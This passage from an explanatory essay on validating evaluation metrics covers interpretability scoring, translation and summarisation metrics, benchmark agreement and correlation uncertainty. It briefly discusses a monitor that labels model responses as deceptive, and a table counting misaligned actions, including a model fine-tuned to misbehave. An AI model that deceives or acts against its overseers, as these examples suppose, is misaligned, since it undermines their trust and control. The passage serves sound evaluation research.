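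None of these figures covers borderline cases. GPT-4o had labelled each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and Yoo and Skapars removed the ambiguous ones, which a monitor in real use would also have to score. A study could separate the difficulty of borderline cases from a failure to transfer by testing clear and borderline responses in both the old domain and the new one. Poor results on borderline responses in the old domain would suggest difficulty, and poor results on clear responses in the new domain a failure to transfer. Borderline responses would need graded labels, such as the average of several human ratings, because a yes-or-no label would be largely arbitrary.

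### How automated explanation scoring works

Selection of examples is especially important in automated interpretability, where researchers use language models to describe what the parts of another model respond to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual method, and later researchers applied it to SAE features. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the original version, which works like this:

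1. Researchers run the model they want to study (GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model) on 50,000 texts. They record how strongly one of its neurons activates on each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. They show the 20 texts with the strongest activations to a second model, GPT-4, which writes a short description, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
3. They give the description to another copy of GPT-4, along with some test excerpts, but not the activations. GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token. This step is called simulation.
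4. The score is Pearson's r between the predicted and actual activations, over all the tokens in the test excerpts.

Here the correlation is itself the metric. It measures how well one description predicts one neuron's activations, and it depends on how much those activations vary across the excerpts.

Bills and colleagues chose those excerpts in two ways. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), "top-and-random" scoring uses five excerpts on which the neuron activates most strongly and five random ones, while "random-only" scoring uses five random ones. Top-and-random scoring includes the top excerpts because most neurons and features are rarely active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a typical SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, five random excerpts have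 about a one in 2,000 chance of containing at least one activation. Without any activations, there is nothing to correlate, so random-only scoring is impractical for such a feature unless researchers use many thousands of excerpts.

Top-and-random scoring therefore produces a usable number with little effort, but like an extreme-group design, it can inflate the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that random-only scores were significantly lower, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives tested, especially in early layers.

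Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, give both scores for the same models. They compared GPT-2-style models with their own design, CRATE, which makes neurons activate more sparsely. These are average scores across layers, on the paper's own scale:

| Layers in model | GPT-2, top-and-random | GPT-2, random-only | CRATE, top-and-random | CRATE, random-only |
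|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.95 | 8.05 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 1.37 | 9.1 | 8.43 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 3.14 | 7.96 | 6.36 |
| 12 | 6.34 | 2.67 | 6.8 | 5.12 |

Random-only scores are lower than top-and-random scores except in the one-layer models, and the drop is much larger for GPT-2 than for CRATE. The choice of excerpts therefore changes the comparison between the two designs. With 12 layers, CRATE is 7% ahead on top-and-random scoring, which is negligible given how much scores vary between layers. On random-only scoring, its score is nearly double GPT-2's. Bai and Ma think GPT-2's scores drop more because its neurons also activate on unrelated text, which random excerpts are better at exposing.

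### Why descriptions that are too broad can score well

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the feature's description is just "the word 'stop'", and that "stop" appears 1,000 times in a collection of 10 million tokens, 100 of them after "don't" or "won't". A simulator using this description predicts an activation on all 1,000. If activations are either on or off, the correlation between predicted and actual activations over the whole collection is √(100/1,000), or 0.32.

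If the test uses five top excerpts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long, the score will usually be a perfect 1.0. The top excerpts all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", so the prediction is right for those, and the random excerpts have only about a 3% chance of containing "stop".

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether high-scoring neuron descriptions from Bills and colleagues were accurate. They sampled 300 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of neurons had reached. For each description, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. The neurons activated 64% of the time. They also searched a large text collection for tokens that activated each neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50%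 of those tokens.

The second figure is partly a result of counting any value above zero as an activation, which meant a description could lose marks for missing very weak ones. Someone who only cares about strong activations might reasonably find the test too strict. But the first figure is harder to dismiss, because over a third of the phrases that fitted a description did not activate the neuron at all.

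Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the original scores and F1, a measure that combines their two percentages. But all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score might have shown little correlation over such a narrow range. The result does suggest that ranking descriptions by score is not worthwhile within that range, but we can't tell from this sample whether a score of 0.8 indicates a better description than a score of 0.2.

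### What happens at weaker activations

One response is to include examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues did this by dividing each feature's activations into deciles, or tenths, from weakest to strongest. They found that the choice of examples affects even the description the model writes before scoring. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but did not fit the rest. Descriptions based on examples from every decile were sometimes too broad to be informative. Sampling at random from a wider set of activating examples gave descriptions that covered more cases, sometimes at the expense of the strongest ones.

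A description might fit weak activations badly because the description is poor or because those activations have no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided the first possibility by using no descriptions. They asked people to pick the odd one out from five excerpts, four that activated a feature and one that did not. The four activating excerpts all came from the same decile of activation strength. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles, compared with 20% for guessing. The people were the researchers themselves, but language models had similar results, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

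Accuracy was up to 20% higher with the strongest activations than with the weakest, but even with the weakest it was well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in the lower deciles. So weak activations carry some information, and leaving them out removes examples a good description should cover.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When four excerpts had the strongest activations and one had the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If strong and weak activations always meant the same thing, it should have done no better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. This suggests that a description written from the top examples may cover only part of what a feature responds to.

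### Scores that do not need the description

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed yes-or-no tests that need less. In "detection", a model uses the feature's description to predict whether an excerpt activates the feature. In "fuzzing", the excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

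A description can have high balanced accuracy and still be useless for finding a feature's activations in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using the description accepts 80% of activating excerpts and 2% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.89. If one excerpt in 10,000 activates the feature, only about one in 250 accepted excerpts will activate it. This problem doesn't show up on the test set because activating excerpts are far more common there than in ordinary text.

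Researchers may also leave clues to the answer in the way they construct the examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Most of the activating excerpts were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token was nearly always marked. It was hardly ever marked in the non-activating excerpts. Chen tried a rule that classifies an excerpt as activating whenever its ninth token is marked, ignoring both the description and the text. Across 500 features from GPT-2 small, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the AI scorers, which had the descriptions.

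Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts had been in random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the AI scorers in just over half of the runs. But non-activating excerpts also had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in activating excerpts, and a rule based only on the number of marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

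The AI scorers were not necessarily using the shortcuts. When the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, they usually gave the right one, although there were only 16 such cases per scorer. They were somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, but this may mean either that they used the count or only that some features are easier. The main problem is that a score of 0.838 is not, on its own, evidence that the description was good.

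Top-and-random scoring has a similar weakness. The files that Bills and colleagues released list each neuron's five top excerpts first. Chen found that predicting activity on every token in those five excerpts, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not know the order, but the comparison shows how much correlation one can get by telling top excerpts from random ones without knowing which tokens activate the neuron. Chen recommends also reporting the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average.

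A simple check is to give the scorer the wrong description. Chen built new test sets from ordinary text, with the strongest activation at a random position, and used Jev, a commercial model, as the simulator. Over 49 features, the average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions clearly contained information about the features. On Neuronpedia's excerpts, Jev's average for the same features was 0.478, though those excerpts were also shorter and a larger share of them were activating.

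Even a score that passes this check may not show that a model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to language models with random weights and found that the explanation scores could be similar to those for trained models. This is possibly because even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input, so a feature might respond to a particular word without the network having learned to use it. A claim that high scores reflect learning therefore needs scores from a random network for comparison.

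### Scores that change with the draw

Researchers usually score each feature on one random selection of examples. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the process with different selections to see whether the same features would score well. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models. Their measure of consistency was the intraclass correlation, a form of reliability. It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time, and around 0 if the scores differ as much between repeats as between features. These are the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M:

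| What they changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

For the larger model, Apertus-8B, the figures for a new random draw were −0.05, 0.07 and 0.16. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A researcher who used one draw to pick the "most interpretable" features by either score would be picking largely at random.

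A feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia, so low consistency between text collections is not necessarily a fault. But van der Ben and colleagues found low consistency even between two general collections of web text, where a difference in content is a less plausible explanation.

Averages over many features were steadier. Across four text collections, the mean detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 and the mean simulation score from 0.567 to 0.705. The variation in the simulation score could easily exceed the difference between two types of SAE if their developers used different texts. So SAEs being compared mainly need to be scored on the same examples, but choosing individual features requires many more examples for each.

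How many more depends on the reliability of a single draw. If R is that reliability and the draws are independent, the average of k draws has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics. To reach a reliability of 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues consider good, the smaller model would need about 6 draws for fuzzing and 14 for detection. For simulation, the estimated reliability is zero or below, so the formula gives no sufficient number of draws.

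Simulation scores are not always this unstable. Chen found a rank correlation of 0.73 between Jev's scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the new test sets. The scorers, models and excerpts all differed from those of van der Ben and colleagues, and Chen used the same descriptions in both test sets, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Researchers who rank features by explanation score should repeat the ranking on at least one fresh draw of examples and report how closely the two rankings agree.

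## Recompute the agreement among systems of similar quality

A study can include every available system and still overstate how useful a metric is. Researchers usually validate a metric on a mixture of strong and weak systems, often because the sample spans several years of releases, but then use it to choose between close competitors, such as two versions of the same model. A metric that can only separate good systems from terrible ones may do very well in the validation and still not help with that choice.

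Some of the best evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has compared translation metrics with human ratings every year since 2007. In 2019, leading metrics had correlations of about 0.9 with human scores when every translation system was included. But for 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or became negative as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best four systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined those results to find out why.

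### Remove the outliers, then put them back

Very different patterns can have the same r, so the first step is to plot the metric against the outcome. Mathur and colleagues then look for outliers, meaning systems that people rated much higher or much lower than the rest:

1. Find the median human score and each system's distance from it.
2. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483. The result is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The multiplier makes it equal to the standard deviation when scores have a normal distribution.
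3. Divide each system's distance by the MAD, and remove any system for which the answer is above 2.5.
4. Recompute the correlation.

In the six-model table from the first section, the median number of misaligned actions is 3.5 and the MAD is 2.2. Model F, which the laboratory fine-tuned to misbehave, is 5.2 MADs from the median, so the rule removes it, and r drops from 0.90 to 0.50. A rule based on standard deviations from the mean would have missed F, because F raises both the mean and the standard deviation and is only 2.0 standard deviations away. In a sample of six, no value can be more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean.

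The rule deliberately does not use the metric's own scores. If people rate a system as average and the metric gives it a terrible score, that is an error in the metric, and removing the system would hide it.

These are some of the correlations that Mathur and colleagues found before and after removing outliers:

| Translation from–to | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
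| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English–Finnish | 12 → 11 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.48 |
| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

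BLEU, the traditional standard, counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. ESIM and YiSi-1 use a language model to compare the meaning of the two translations. YiSi-2 compares the machine translation with the original text, so it needs no human translation.

For English–German, all four metrics looked good at first. YiSi-2 had correctly given a low score to one very bad system, and this was enough to produce a correlation of 0.92. Without that system and a second outlier, its scores were unrelated to human ratings of the remaining 20.

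Removing outliers narrows the range, so we should expect some drop even for a good metric. The range formula from the second section can be rearranged to show how much narrower the range would have to be to explain a given drop:

u = [r' / √(1 − r'²)] ÷ [r / √(1 − r²)]

Here r and r' are the correlations before and after removal, and u is the standard deviation of the human scores after removal divided by the standard deviation before. For English–German, the correlations imply a u of 0.35 for BLEU, 0.36 for ESIM and 0.33 for YiSi-1, so all three drops are consistent with the spread of human scores shrinking to about a third. The same shrinkage should have lowered YiSi-2's correlation to about 0.6, but it fell to −0.01, most likely because the original correlation came almost entirely from the outliers.

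For English–Kazakh, the same narrowing of range would explain both BLEU's fall from 0.85 to 0.58 and ESIM's fall from 0.98 to 0.90, since u is 0.44 for BLEU and 0.42 for ESIM. BLEU falls further because it was already the weaker metric before the outliers were removed, and a narrower range reduces a correlation of 0.85 more than one of 0.98.

Gujarati–English is the counterexample, because removing one poor system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Most metrics had scored that system too high, and a paper that reported only the second figure would hide this serious error. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, and a reader should ask for both correlations.

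### Some outliers are the systems people will use next

In grammatical error correction, a metric's agreement with human rankings can depend heavily on a few unusual entries. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, collected human rankings of 15 sets of corrections to students' essays and treated three sets as outliers. One was the uncorrected original text, which people ranked last. The others were a fluent rewrite by human experts and the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which people ranked first and second. Applying the MAD rule to the paper's edit-based human scores identifies the same three.

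They then tested M², a standard metric that compares a system's edits with those of human correctors:

| Entries compared | M²'s correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| The 12 others | 0.79 |
| The 12 and the uncorrected text | 0.93 |
| The 12 and the two fluent versions | −0.24 |
| All 15 | 0.57 |

The rise to 0.93 provides almost no evidence, because text with no edits automatically gets the lowest M² score and people can be expected to rank it last too. The fall to −0.24 is much more informative. M² gives low scores to extensive rewriting that doesn't match its reference edits, even when people prefer the result. SOME, a metric trained on human ratings, stayed between 0.89 and 0.97 in all four comparisons.

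GPT-3.5 was unusual among the systems in this study, but large language models have since become an obvious choice for correcting text. The 0.79 would badly mislead someone choosing between such models. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend using the 12 ordinary entries as a baseline, then adding the fluent ones back to see whether a metric can judge them. The MAD rule can find unusual systems, but whether to exclude them depends on which systems the metric will be used to compare. A bad system that nobody would deploy can usually be excluded, but there is more reason to keep an unusually good one because many others like it may follow.

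### Slide a window along the ranking

Even without outliers, a ranking can include easy comparisons if its systems range from mediocre to excellent, and a user may care about only part of that range. To examine each part, one can sort the systems by human score, compute the metric's correlation with those scores for the worst eight, then shift the group up one system at a time, recomputing the correlation until reaching the best eight.

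The number of systems in the window should stay the same. When the WMT organisers went from all the systems to the best four, they changed both the quality and the number of systems, so it was unclear which change had lowered the correlation. Mathur and colleagues used fixed windows of four and eight systems to separate the two effects.

Correlations computed over only four systems were unstable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was +1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups share three systems. YiSi-2 reached a perfect correlation in some of the small English–German samples, but had no correlation with human scores over the 20 systems left after removing outliers.

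Chance alone can produce such swings. If a metric and an outcome are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation r from −1 to +1 is equally likely in a sample of four, so one sample in five will have a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. Among samples of eight, about one in 60 will.

Mathur and colleagues found that correlations were steadier in larger windows and did not consistently fall as the systems got better. They concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few for this method to show whether metrics become less reliable for strong systems. The alarming results for the top four in 2019 may have been mostly noise. The drop also didn't track translation quality as expected. It appeared for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality, but for English–Chinese, where the best systems were close to human quality,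 correlations rose as the comparison narrowed.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 12 entries. Most metrics' correlations with human rankings swung between positive and negative in windows of four, but were fairly stable in windows of eight. M² and two other common metrics were often uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the human rankings, while SOME performed best. Comparing metrics over the same windows is more convincing than interpreting a single drop in correlation, because all the metrics are tested on the same small sample.

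### Count correct choices by size of gap

Someone choosing between two systems wants to know whether the higher-scoring one is better. Pairwise accuracy measures how often this is true, as the share of pairs that the metric and the outcome put in the same order. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2.

In the six-model table, pairwise accuracy is 80%. The metric correctly ranks all five pairs that include F, but only two of the four pairs whose metric scores differ by one point.

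Accuracy falls for close pairs even if nothing goes wrong with the metric. Suppose that the metric and the outcome are both normally distributed across systems with a correlation of r, and that two systems differ by g standard deviations on the metric. The chance that the higher-scoring system is really better is

Φ(rg / √(2(1 − r²)))

| Gap on the metric, in standard deviations | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
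|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 53% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 64% | 77% |
| 1 | 66% | 76% | 93% |
| 2 | 79% | 92% | 99.8% |
| All pairs together | 67% | 75% | 86% |

So a metric with a correlation of 0.9 is only slightly more accurate than chance at ranking two systems a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If a study reports accuracy by size of gap, those figures should be compared with a table like this one, not with the accuracy over all pairs.

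Mathur and colleagues examined 1,362 pairs of translation systems in this way. When two systems had significantly different BLEU scores but were less than 3 points apart, people saw no significant difference between them in more than half of cases. When the gap was 3 to 5 points, people still saw no significant difference in about a quarter of cases. Most published improvements at the time were 1 or 2 points. Using several metrics gave limited protection against mistakes, because more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics.

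*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) applied the idea to systems that summarise news articles. The usual metric for these systems is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. In the recent papers that Deutsch, Dror and Roth surveyed, the average reported improvement was 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the single-word version. They then computed τ using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by 0.5 points or less.

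Over all pairs, ROUGE had a τ of 0.45 with human judgements in one dataset and 0.73 in another. Over the close pairs, its τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0, which means it ordered 54% and 50% of them as humans did. In the first dataset, the τ of a newer metric, BERTScore, fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

Deutsch and colleagues rightly conclude that ROUGE has benefited from easy comparisons, since systems in these datasets can be 5 or 10 points apart. But their result doesn't show that ROUGE gets worse when systems are close, because its usual errors are already large compared with half a point. In the first dataset, the pairs within 0.5 points were the closest fifth of all pairs. Under the normal model above, a metric with a τ of 0.45 over all pairs should have a τ of about 0.09 over the closest fifth, almost exactly what they found for ROUGE. BERTScore should have dropped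 to about 0.26 and did better than that. A half-point improvement in ROUGE is still almost no evidence that a summariser has improved.

They are cautious about the exact values because there were so few close pairs. The first dataset has 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, and the closest fifth contains 24. If the human verdicts on two of those 24 pairs had been reversed, τ would have changed by 0.17.

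### The human ratings may be the problem

Low agreement on close pairs can also come from noise in the human judgments. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the articles on which people had judged the summarisers, the τ between two human rankings of the same systems was only about 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the pairs that changed order were presumably close in quality.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) estimates that when two translation systems truly differ by one point on a 100-point scale, picking the better one 90% of the time requires at least 10,000 judgements, even from annotators who make no random errors. In 2019, WMT typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 judgements per system, and less than 3 points separated the five best Chinese–English systems.

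In this analysis, people's ratings are right on average but vary a lot between samples, while a metric's scores vary little but may consistently favour the wrong system. When two systems are close in quality, the metric can therefore make fewer errors than the human ratings. Wei and Jia calculate that BERTScore made as few errors across WMT's translation systems as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system. They also mention a case from 2020 in which most metrics disagreed with the human verdict on two systems, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics.

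This calculation shows that disagreement on close pairs is weak evidence against a metric when there are few human ratings. It does not show that metrics are generally reliable for close pairs. BERTScore found significant differences in over half of the pairs where people found none, but a biased metric can repeatedly find significant differences that are wrong. The calculation also assumes that the human ratings are unbiased. Wei and Jia recommend reporting pairwise accuracy next to the highest accuracy that noisy human labels would allow. For their translation data, this ceiling was about 95% over all pairs, and it would be lower for close ones.

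### How WMT judges metrics now

WMT has since moved from Pearson's r to a form of pairwise accuracy for ranking metrics on whole systems. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used soft pairwise accuracy, which allows for uncertainty in both sets of scores. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value for the claim that the first system is better, and the same test on the metric's scores gives another. The metric's credit for that pair is

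1 − |p (human) − p (metric)|

and its score is the average over all pairs. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the metric and the people lean in opposite directions, but neither leans far, and the metric gets 0.90. If they are 0.01 and 0.99, it gets only 0.02. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would count both as equally wrong.

To test metrics on single passages, Lavie and colleagues compared different translations of the same text and gave metrics credit for correctly predicting ties. Metrics based on large language models did best at ranking systems, while older metrics such as YiSi-1 did best on single passages. The better metric therefore depends on whether the user is choosing between translation systems or between translations of one passage.

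In 2026, WMT kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems. For single passages, it switched to a Pearson correlation of pairwise differences, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on a family of translation models. The best metric had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924 across eight translation directions. WMT (2026) explains that the human ratings are also more direct comparisons now, because annotators see three systems' translations at once.

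Soft pairwise accuracy limits the influence of any one outlier, because a metric can get no more than full credit for each pair that includes a terrible system. But it still averages easy and hard pairs together. For the 2025 task, the organisers chose about 20 systems per language pair to cover a wide range of quality, and 20 systems make 190 pairs. When systems are close in quality, even a useless metric can score well above the 0.5 expected from guessing in ordinary pairwise accuracy. If the systems do not differ in quality or on the metric, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a metric whose p-values are unrelated to the human ones scores about 0.67 on average. A reader who wants to compare close competitors still needs the results broken down by the size of the gap between systems.

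### Benchmarks agree less about neighbouring models

Developers of a new AI benchmark often validate it by showing that it ranks models in much the same order as an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied this practice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using dozens of benchmarks and more than 200 language models. They compared models drawn at random from the whole ranking with runs of neighbours, such as those ranked third to seventh. For the same number of models, benchmarks agreed less about the order of neighbours than about the order of randomly drawn models, and the difference grew as the number of models shrank.

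Both samples had the same number of models, so sample size cannot explain the difference. Neighbouring models have similar scores, so small errors can change their order. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models. They point out that a benchmark that cannot reliably separate its own top three should not be expected to agree with another benchmark about them.

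Perlitz and colleagues also compared agreement in different parts of the ranking. The average τ was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. The weakest models had by far the most varied scores, which probably explains much of their higher agreement. Agreement was lowest in the middle rather than at the top, which is evidence against the idea that strong models are especially hard to rank. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this pattern.

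The number of models also mattered. With only a few, the standard deviation of τ between random samples approached 0.25. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two popular benchmarks of chatbot quality, τ could range from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. A developer with a handful of models could honestly report either figure. One of the cited benchmark papers used six models in three sizes.

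Whether a result counts as "high agreement" also depends on the choice of established benchmark and correlation coefficient. Across 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities. Across pairs of benchmarks, Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than τ when τ was low and about 0.1 higher when it was high. Some researchers apply the same threshold to both coefficients, even though an r of 0.8 corresponded to a τ of about 0.7.

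Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining several established benchmarks into one reference, then judging a new benchmark's agreement with it against that of existing benchmarks instead of a fixed threshold. They count a benchmark as agreeing if its agreement score is no more than one standard deviation below the average. This helps with the choice of coefficient, but the test is lenient because, if agreement scores are normally distributed, 84% of benchmarks will pass even if none agrees with the reference very well.

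### Wide samples, narrow samples and what to report

Perlitz and colleagues also recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods. This alone reduced the standard deviation of their agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.20, and all their recommendations together reduced it to 0.10. Deutsch and colleagues prefer to use only pairs of systems that researchers would realistically compare, which they consider more principled than removing outliers.

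A result from a wide sample of systems is more likely to hold up when someone repeats the study, partly because big differences in quality are easy to detect. For the same reason, a steady τ of 0.8 over all models may not help much in deciding which of two release candidates is safer. A sample of similar systems tests the metric on that kind of choice, but its result may be mostly noise. Even with plenty of systems, an evaluator may not be able to afford enough human judgements to establish which of two close ones is better.

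Neither sample can replace the other, and there is little reason to choose, because both use the same data. Perlitz and colleagues themselves suggest reporting agreement for runs of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, averaged over many runs, and Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting several sizes of gap next to the usual correlation. A full report would include:

- the correlation over all systems, with a scatter plot
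- the correlation without outliers, naming each system removed and the reason
- the average correlation over windows of two or three sizes, with the number of windows
- pairwise accuracy by size of gap on the metric, with the number of pairs in each group

A window groups systems with similar outcomes, but a user does not know the outcomes in advance. Someone who has only the metric's scores can look up the gap between them instead. Both kinds of average are based on less independent evidence than they seem to be, because neighbouring windows share most of their systems and each system belongs to many pairs.

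Computing the agreement at several levels of closeness also helps to explain a drop. If accuracy declines gradually as the gap between systems shrinks, roughly as in the normal model, the metric is probably sound but imprecise, and a user should act only on large gaps. If the correlation collapses when one or two systems are removed from the sample, as YiSi-2's did, there was little evidence beyond those systems. If agreement is low only among close systems, and the human ratings of those systems are also noisy, the study cannot show whether the metric is at fault.

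In that last case, Deutsch and colleagues suggest spending the budget on direct comparisons between similar systems rather than on more systems of widely varying quality, which would not help. A laboratory could likewise run many more test episodes on the two or three models it is seriously considering for release, and none on models it would never release.

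## Count the independent data points and state the uncertainty

The uncertainty in a correlation depends mainly on the number of independent data points, which papers often omit or overstate.

### Fisher's interval

The usual confidence interval for Pearson's r comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Since r cannot go above 1, its errors are lopsided near the top of the scale: an estimate of 0.90 can be far too high but not far too low. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly symmetrical, and about the same size whatever the true correlation. To get a 95% interval from n units:

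1. Convert r to z = artanh r, which equals ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].
2. Compute the standard error, 1/√(n − 3).
3. Go 1.96 standard errors down and up from z.
4. Convert both ends back with r = tanh z.

For the six-model table from the first section, r is 0.90, so z is 1.47. The standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58, which gives a 95% interval for z of 0.34 to 2.60. Converting back gives an interval for r of 0.33 to 0.99.

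| Reported r | 6 units | 10 units | 20 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.68 to 0.89 | −0.41 to 0.78 | −0.16 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 to 0.93 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 0.7 | −0.26 to 0.96 | 0.13 to 0.92 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

An r of 0.5 is compatible with no relationship even with ten models, the minimum that Perlitz and colleagues recommend. Estimating an r of 0.5 to within about 0.1 takes roughly 220 units, which is feasible when the units are texts or features but rarely when they are models.

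Rank correlations need a slightly wider interval. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* follows Bonett and Wright in replacing the variance 1/(n − 3) with (1 + r²/2)/(n − 3). For the six models' Spearman correlation of 0.71, this gives an interval of −0.36 to 0.97.

Fisher's method assumes that the units are independent random draws from the population of use and that both variables are normally distributed. When those assumptions hold, it works well even in small samples. In simulated samples of 10, 20 and 30 from normal populations, the 95% intervals contained the true correlation 93% to 96% of the time (Humphreys, Puth and colleagues, 2018, *Underestimation of Pearson’s product moment correlation statistic*). But the six-model table has five similar models and one planted outlier, so its interval of 0.33 to 0.99 is probably too optimistic.

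### When to use a permutation test instead

With fewer than about ten units, or with obvious outliers, an exact permutation test is a safer way to check for a relationship. It calculates how often a correlation at least this strong would arise if the outcomes were unrelated to the metric. For the six models, we keep the metric scores in place, assign the six outcomes to the models in every possible order, and compute r each time. In 27 of the 720 orders, r is at least 0.90 in absolute value, so the p-value is 27/720, or 0.038. The standard formula, which assumes normality, gives 0.014.

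In all 27 orders, F, the model fine-tuned to misbehave, keeps its 15 misaligned actions. That happens by chance one time in six, and when it does, r is at least 0.69 however badly the metric ranks the other five models. Much of the apparent evidence therefore comes from this one coincidence. The same test on ranks gives a p-value of 0.14.

The smallest possible p-value for n units without ties is 2/n!, counting correlations in both directions. With four units it is 0.083, so even a perfect correlation cannot be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. With five units it is 0.017.

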